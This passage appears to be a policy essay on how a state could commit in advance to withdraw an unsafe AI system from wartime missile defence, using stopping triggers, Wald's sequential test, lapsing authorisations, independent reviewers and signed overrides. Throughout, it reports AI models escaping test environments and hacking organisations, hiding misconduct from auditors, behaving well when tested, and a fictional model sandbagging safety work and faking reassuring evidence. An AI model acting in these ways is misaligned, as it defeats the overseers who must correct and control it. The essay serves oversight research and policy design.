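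OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can stop briefly, and alone, in a competitive market. OpenAI released a leading model soon after each pause, which is some evidence against the fear that a careful developer will fall hopelessly behind if it pauses. But nobody knows whether the company would have held out for six months while a rival took its customers. Anthropic's case is more discouraging, because the prospect of competition was enough to make it give up an unconditional promise before having to keep it. A government at war would face much greater pressure to abandon such a promise.

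Governments may also treat commercial competition as they would a war. In September 2026, after agreeing with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot". Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, a clear lead is a reason to delay, because a developer that is well ahead can delay without falling behind.

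## How could a state bind itself to drop an unsafe AI system in wartime?

A state could make six arrangements before a war: conditions for ending the system's use, an authorisation that lapses unless someone renews it, reviewers outside the command that uses the system, restrictions short of withdrawal, a fallback that people practise using, and an override that leaders can't use casually. No state is known to have combined all six, so the evidence for each comes from other settings.

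Suppose the AI system helps run a country's missile defences. It points the radars, drafts warnings and assigns interceptors, within limits officers have set.

### Would catching the system be enough?

A state would need to bind itself in advance because its leaders might keep using an AI system even after catching it working against them. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argued that catching an AI trying to escape might not persuade its developer to withdraw it. He also discussed this claim on the podcast Consistently Candid, in *#14 Buck Shlegeris on AI control*. In Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, he returns to the point and adds that a responsible developer might be justified in using a model that it knows to be scheming, meaning secretly working against human control, if the model's work greatly reduced the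 danger from other developers' AI.

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* recommends that developers commit in advance to stop using a model caught trying to escape, and write that commitment into their contracts. Its reason is that by the time a model is caught, many people will want to keep it, and customers may have contracts that penalise the developer for switching it off. A defence ministry could make the same commitment and write it into its agreements with suppliers and allies.

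The escapes of 2026 only partly tested Shlegeris's argument, because the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test and nobody showed that they were scheming. After that hack, Anthropic checked its records and found that several Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and hacked three organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Axios reported in July that OpenAI had also paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. Both companies released stronger models within months.

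A second argument comes from the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which an American company called OpenBrain relies on a model called Agent-4 for its research. Staff find signs that the model is holding back on safety work and thinking about deception when its task gives it no reason to. Worried researchers tell an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials that OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is two months behind. The chief executive proposes extra training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to continue, and the fixes remove the warning signs without correcting the fault in the model.

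This vote is fictional, so it cannot show how a real committee would behave. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that the story also has an ending in which OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The story does help show which rules could have changed the result. Nobody had agreed beforehand what evidence would be enough to stop, some members ran the company under review, and a bare majority could decide to continue. If continuing had required seven of the ten votes, the committee would have had to stop, even with the same votes cast.

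### Triggers fixed in peacetime

Executives stuck better to a stopping rule that others set for them at launch than to one they wrote themselves. OpenAI slowed work on Astra under a threshold it had written more than a year earlier. The main objection to setting triggers for misalignment in advance is that nobody can measure it well. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that researchers do not yet understand, measure or manage misalignment well enough for systems that will soon act more independently and with more at stake. The triggers therefore have to be based mainly on the system's behavior.

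Auditors could count the system's serious unauthorised actions, meaning those that its orders did not permit and that could cause deaths or weaken human control. They should judge each action by the orders in force at the time. Otherwise the command could keep an awkward action out of the count by approving it afterwards, much as loan officers avoided giving borrowers bad grades.

Suppose the state tolerates such actions in 0.1% of cases and considers 0.5% unacceptable. Auditors examine randomly chosen cases one at a time, and after each they can stop the system, clear it or look at another. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed a test for this kind of problem during the Second World War, to check the quality of manufactured goods. Some notation:

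- p₀ = 0.001 is the tolerated rate, and p₁ = 0.005 is the unacceptable one.
- α = 5% is the accepted chance of a false stop when the true rate is p₀.
- β = 10% is the accepted chance of a false continuation when the true rate is p₁.
- k is the number of serious unauthorised actions in the n cases examined so far.

The test uses the likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more probable the record is at the unacceptable rate than at the tolerated one:

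L = (p₁/p₀)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − k) = 5^k × 0.996^(n − k)

Each serious action multiplies L by 5, and each clean case reduces it by about 0.4%. The auditors stop the system when L rises to (1 − β)/α = 0.90/0.05 = 18. They clear it when L falls to β/(1 − α) = 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.

The threshold of 18 limits how often the test stops a tolerable system. Every record that ends in a stop is at least 18 times as probable at the unacceptable rate as at the tolerated one, so if the test stops 90% of unacceptable systems, it stops at most 90%/18 = 5% of tolerable ones. By the same argument, with a lower boundary of 0.105, if the test clears 95% of tolerable systems, it clears at most about 95% × 0.105 = 10% of unacceptable ones.

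Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. After n cases, k of them with serious actions, the score is 1.609k − 0.00401(n − k), and the boundaries are 2.890 and −2.251. With two serious actions, the score is 3.219 minus 0.00401 for each clean case, so it stays above 2.890 for up to 81 clean cases, or 83 cases in all. With no serious actions, the score reaches −2.251 after 562 cases.

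| Serious unauthorised actions | Stop if the latest one comes within | Clear the system after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 562 cases |
| 1 | Never | 964 cases |
| 2 | 83 cases | 1,366 cases |
| 3 | 486 cases | 1,768 cases |

Under Wald's test, a single serious action cannot stop the system, but it adds about 400 cases to the number needed to clear it. If a third action comes at case 490, the auditors keep sampling, which leaves little room to argue about near misses. A fixed-size test with the same error rates would need about 1,340 cases. Wald's test averages about 700 if the true rate of serious actions is 0.5% and about 850 if it is 0.1%, though it can take longer for rates in between.

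Repeated checks without such boundaries mislead reviewers both into stopping acceptable systems and into keeping unsafe ones. Suppose reviewers check the record every day and stop the system as soon as the observed rate reaches 0.5%. One serious action in the first 200 cases is enough to stop it. A system with the tolerated rate of 0.1% has an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), more than three times the intended 5% chance of a false stop. Later checks raise that chance further.

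A sponsor can also exploit repeated testing. A system that fails at the unacceptable rate has a 37% chance of handling 200 cases in a row without a failure. If the sponsor can restart the count after each failure, the chance that at least one of three attempts reaches 200 is about 75%. The count should therefore continue through software updates unless the reviewers agree that an update has produced a different system. In that case, the new system should operate under restrictions until it passes its own test.

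### Where the statistics fail

Wald's test assumes that auditors recognise every serious action in the cases they examine. If they miss half, a true rate of 0.5% looks like 0.25%, and the chance of finding none in 562 consecutive cases rises from 6% to 24%. Auditors who use the AI system to search its own records may miss far more than half, because a misaligned system has an incentive to omit evidence of such actions.

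A misaligned system may also behave well whenever it detects an audit. The podcast host Robert Wiblin describes cases reported by Anthropic in which models tried to hide misconduct from their assessors. A clean record can then make deception more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the missile-defence system is deceptive and behaves perfectly under audit, and a 90% chance that it is honest and errs at the tolerated rate. The deceptive system always produces 562 clean cases, while the honest one does so 57% of the time. After 562 clean cases, the chance of deception is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.57) = 16%, up from 10% before the audit.

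Auditors can reduce this problem by examining ordinary work afterwards, using records that the system cannot alter, but they can't be sure they have removed it. Clearing a system should therefore mean only that its observed error rate is no reason to stop using it.

The test also counts a wrongly silenced alarm the same as an attempt to fire interceptors without permission. It can be slow, too. If the system handles 1,000 cases a day, auditors examine 50 of them, and the true rate of serious unauthorised actions is 0.5%, the test takes about 14 days on average. By then the system has taken about 70 such actions. That may be bearable if most of them waste an interceptor, but one might start a wider war.

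### Evidence that should be enough alone

Redwood Research distinguishes a single act that is clearly an attempt to cause an unacceptable outcome from a pattern of actions that each prove little. Wald's test suits patterns. The most important factor in judging a single act is how rarely a sound system would do the same thing.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that, within a year, a misaligned system tries to disable its monitors and reviewers confirm the attempt. A sound system has a one-in-100,000 chance over the same period of doing something that looks the same after investigation. A confirmed attempt is then 10,000 times as likely if the system is misaligned. Even if the reviewers had put the chance of misalignment at only 1%, the confirmed attempt would raise it to 99%.

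A confirmed attempt by the system to disable or deceive its monitors, copy itself to unapproved machines, or take control of weapons its orders don't cover should be enough to end its use. Reviewers should disconnect the system first, but they still have to rule out an operator's instruction, an enemy intrusion and an ordinary fault as the cause. Even if an enemy staged the act to make the state drop a good system, a system that an enemy can manipulate into seizing interceptors is unfit to control them until engineers have fixed the vulnerability.

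Weaker signs should lead to restrictions, whether they are odd readings of the system's internal activity, misbehaviour in an artificial test, or the discovery that similar models have schemed. Suppose an alarm based on internal readings goes off for 20% of misaligned systems and 5% of sound ones. One alarm raises a 1% chance of misalignment to 4%. Two independent alarms raise it to 14%, but if the same harmless quirk triggers both, the second adds almost nothing. The evidence against Agent-4 was of this kind, so the people in the story who called it inconclusive were right, but that did not justify carrying on at almost full speed.

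### An authorisation that lapses

No list of triggers will cover every fault, so the system's authority to operate should also expire every 30 days unless reviewers renew it. The best evidence for a fixed expiry backed by a funding cutoff is the American bombing of Cambodia, which stopped the day its funding ended. By contrast, presidents have found legal arguments for exceeding the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. The authorisation should therefore end on a calendar date, after which spending on the system is banned and its access keys no longer work. The AI system should have no part in renewing its own keys.

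The authorisation has to cover every use. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with a British government institute before deployment, but it counts only outside use as deployment, so the institute never sees the models that OpenBrain keeps for itself. A ministry could avoid review in the same way by calling operational use a trial. An unfinished audit shouldn't count as a pass. If Wald's test has reached neither boundary by the renewal date, the reviewers could renew the authorisation for restricted use only.

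The main objection is that a lapse in the system's authorization could leave the country undefended during an attack. A refusal to renew should therefore start a handover to the fallback over several days, unless the system has committed a grave act. Reviewers could also decide at an unannounced time in the last ten days of each authorization period, so that the enemy can't plan around the date.

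Routine approval is harder to prevent, since twelve renewals a year can easily become a formality. Four renewals a year might each get more attention, but a fault that no trigger caught would then go an average of 45 days before the next decision, instead of 15. A long renewal period suits a system that rarely changes, but even 30 days is generous for one that receives new software every week.

### Reviewers outside the command

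A permanent body of perhaps ten people would run the audits and decide on renewals. The legislature would appoint its members, who would get security clearances in peacetime and would not work for the command or the supplier. The experiments suggest that newcomers are less attached to a project, though not necessarily better at judging it. The wartime reviews suggest that reviewers also need authority, since Monro could act on his own advice at Gallipoli but Butt could only report on the bombing.

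The body could renew the system's authorization by simple majority in ordinary months but require seven votes out of ten after a trigger. Four cautious members could then block a system that the other six consider safe. This drawback is one reason for having an override.

Security clearances could undermine the body's independence. In the scenario *AI 2027*, when the government requires clearances for work on OpenBrain's models, the company sidelines or dismisses people sympathetic to AI safety, fearing they might leak information. A real clearance process could also remove the people most likely to object, so the defence ministry shouldn't control it alone. The legislature could publish how many nominees the process rejects and let rejected nominees appeal to a judge.

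The reviewers may also depend on the system they are judging. They live in the cities it protects, and no appointment rule can change that. They can at least avoid relying on it for evidence by using simpler tools from another supplier and reading a random sample of records themselves, although simpler tools will miss things the system could have found. Relying on the system for evidence ends badly in *AI 2027*, where Agent-4's successor arranges reassuring evidence for the committee that is supposed to control it.

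### Restricting before withdrawing

If the only choices are full use and withdrawal, reviewers will hesitate to act on weak evidence. The Center for AI Safety describes a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or fully shut down their systems. A military version could include a middle level at which the system only gives advice and people carry out every action.

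In the earlier wartime example, full use of the system has an advantage of 50 over the fallback and does a harm of 1,000 if the system is misaligned. Advice-only use keeps 40 of the advantage and reduces the harm to 200. If q is the chance of misalignment, full use is worth 50 − 1,000q and advice-only use is worth 40 − 200q. Advice-only use is therefore best when q is between 1.25% and 20%, and withdrawal is best above 20%. Without the advice-only option, the state would keep the system in full use until q reached the earlier limit of 5%.

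| Evidence | Chance of misalignment | Full use | Advice only | Withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No alarm | 1% | 40 | 38 | 0 |
| One weak alarm | 4% | 11 | 32 | 0 |
| Two independent alarms | 14% | −89 | 12 | 0 |
| One confirmed grave act | 99% | −940 | −158 | 0 |

The benefit of advice-only use depends on officers checking the advice. If tired officers approve everything, the harm stays at 1,000, and advice-only use is worse than full use at every level of risk because it is slower and no safer. Trainers can test whether officers are checking by occasionally inserting wrong recommendations in exercises and counting how many are rejected.

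A sponsor may also use a mild restriction to avoid a stronger one, as OpenBrain's chief executive did by offering extra monitoring instead of a halt. Each restriction should therefore have a deadline, such as 14 days. If the reviewers haven't restored the system by then, it moves to the next stricter level.

### A fallback in use

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best recent evidence on switching systems, although no safety fault caused it. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that the Pentagon got six months to switch because the model was already part of military platforms. Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers. He called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified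 AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The switch still finished late because Claude was in several systems, according to the Korean news report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

Michael proposes using several models. That helps if one supplier falls behind or withdraws, but it protects less well against misalignment because models trained in similar ways may share the fault. Redwood Research suggests that a company that finds a model scheming should halt almost all use of every model at least as capable. Under that policy, the Pentagon would also have to stop using its other leading models. The fallback should therefore be an older, weaker model or a method that needs no advanced AI. OpenBrain's safety team similarly proposes returning to Agent-3.

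Switching to another AI model also carries risks. Operators learn a model's typical mistakes over months of use. A researcher on automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, told Scientific American that people may keep checking for Claude's mistakes when the new model makes different ones.

Crews should regularly run the missile defences on the fallback system, perhaps for one quiet day a month. This would give up about 3% of the AI system's advantage, but it would also let crews measure that advantage, which a minister arguing for an override will want to exaggerate. Commanders will object to deliberately using a worse system during a war, and they will sometimes be right. The rule could let them postpone a drill but not cancel it.

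### A signed override

The head of government should hold the override power personally. Each override would last 14 days and require a signed statement of the system's advantage over the fallback and the estimated chance and size of any harm. A legislative committee that includes the opposition would receive the statement within 24 hours, and the public would see it after a fixed delay. The defence minister shouldn't hold this power, because US defence secretaries have routinely saved their own department's programmes under the Nunn-McCurdy Act.

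A leader could keep renewing a 14-day override by signing it again every fortnight. To prevent this, the law could allow only two overrides, 28 days in total, and then require a vote of the legislature to keep using the system. Starting a new operation or installing new software should not reset the count.

After a confirmed grave act, the conditions should be stricter. Redwood Research proposes that a company disclose the discovery and use the model again only if independent experts, preferably appointed by the government, believe that using it is the best way to reduce risk. The company should also publish its reasons and name the experts. Shlegeris doubts that companies would be this responsible. A state at war could not disclose everything, but it could give the same information to the cleared committee and require the reviewers' consent before the leader's override took effect.

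The most serious objection is that a leader may claim a constitutional right to ignore the law, as Hegseth did when senators asked about the war with Iran. No design can stop a leader whom the armed forces obey and the courts won't challenge. Expired keys, a ban on spending and a required signature would still make the breach obvious and expose officials who carried it out to later prosecution, and some officials might refuse to take part.

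### If the enemy does not stop

Leaders will object that the enemy will win if only their side drops its AI system. The test of whether to keep the system already includes part of this danger, because the system's advantage over the fallback is worth more when the enemy is strong. Counting the enemy's strength again would exaggerate the case for continuing. The system's past usefulness may also be misleading, because a misaligned system can perform well for months and then fail when the stakes are highest.

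A state at war may sometimes be right to keep using an unsafe AI system. Shlegeris guesses that continuing to use an AI known to be scheming, while taking precautions and learning from each attempt that people catch, might add one to five times the risk already taken. If the risk already taken was 1% and defeat would mean the destruction of the country, a leader could reasonably continue. But he recommends this only in desperate circumstances, and an army that keeps a system because it is short of time and staff may not be able to take the precautions.

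A simple game shows when the enemy's choice matters. Suppose having AI when the other side has none is worth 50, being without it when the other side has it costs 50, and using it brings an expected harm of 30 to the user. The state's results are:

| | Enemy keeps its AI | Enemy drops its AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State keeps its AI | −30 | 20 |
| State drops its AI | −50 | 0 |

Each state is better off keeping its system whatever the other does, so both end up at −30, although both would get 0 if they dropped their systems together. If the expected harm were 60, keeping the system would yield −60 if the enemy kept its own and −10 if it didn't, and each state should drop its system even if the other didn't. So an agreement matters most when the system is dangerous but not dangerous enough for a state to drop it alone.

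The agreement also has to deter cheating. Suppose a state gains 20 by cheating undetected, but if the other side finds out in time, the other side goes back to using its own AI and both get −30. If the chance of detection is d, the cheating state gets 20 − 50d on average, so it expects to lose by cheating once d is above 40%. Verification can therefore help even if it is far from perfect. It has to be better if a cheating state expects to win the war before anyone can respond.

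Limits on large data centres are much easier to verify than limits on which model a missile battery runs. *AI 2027* notes that large data centres are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point for inspections. A missile battery's crew, however, could change the software after inspectors left. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held poison gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield, partly because each feared retaliation. That fear may be a weaker restraint on the use of AI systems, because soldiers notice a gas attack but may never know whether an AI system chose the target.

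States could start with limits they can check by inspecting hardware and sites, such as the size of training facilities or a physical separation between AI systems and nuclear launch controls. They would have to agree on inspectors, probably from neutral countries, before a war. The tools for verifying such limits are not ready. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. This would require a means of verifying that others were complying. The September agreement between Trump and Xi to share information on AI dangers is a much smaller step.

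Timing may be as difficult as the technology, because states are more likely to agree while neither is sure who will lead. In *AI 2027*, China is behind and wants a treaty, but the American side sees no reason to stop while it is winning. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, two rivals are only one month behind the leader, so pausing alone, even briefly, would put more of its lead at risk.

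Redwood Research suggests that clear evidence of a scheming model could also encourage international cooperation. An enemy would suspect a trick if a government only announced that its AI was dangerous. It might take the warning more seriously if the government gave it a test that its engineers could repeat on their own models. But the government would have to be willing to help its enemy find the fault during a war.
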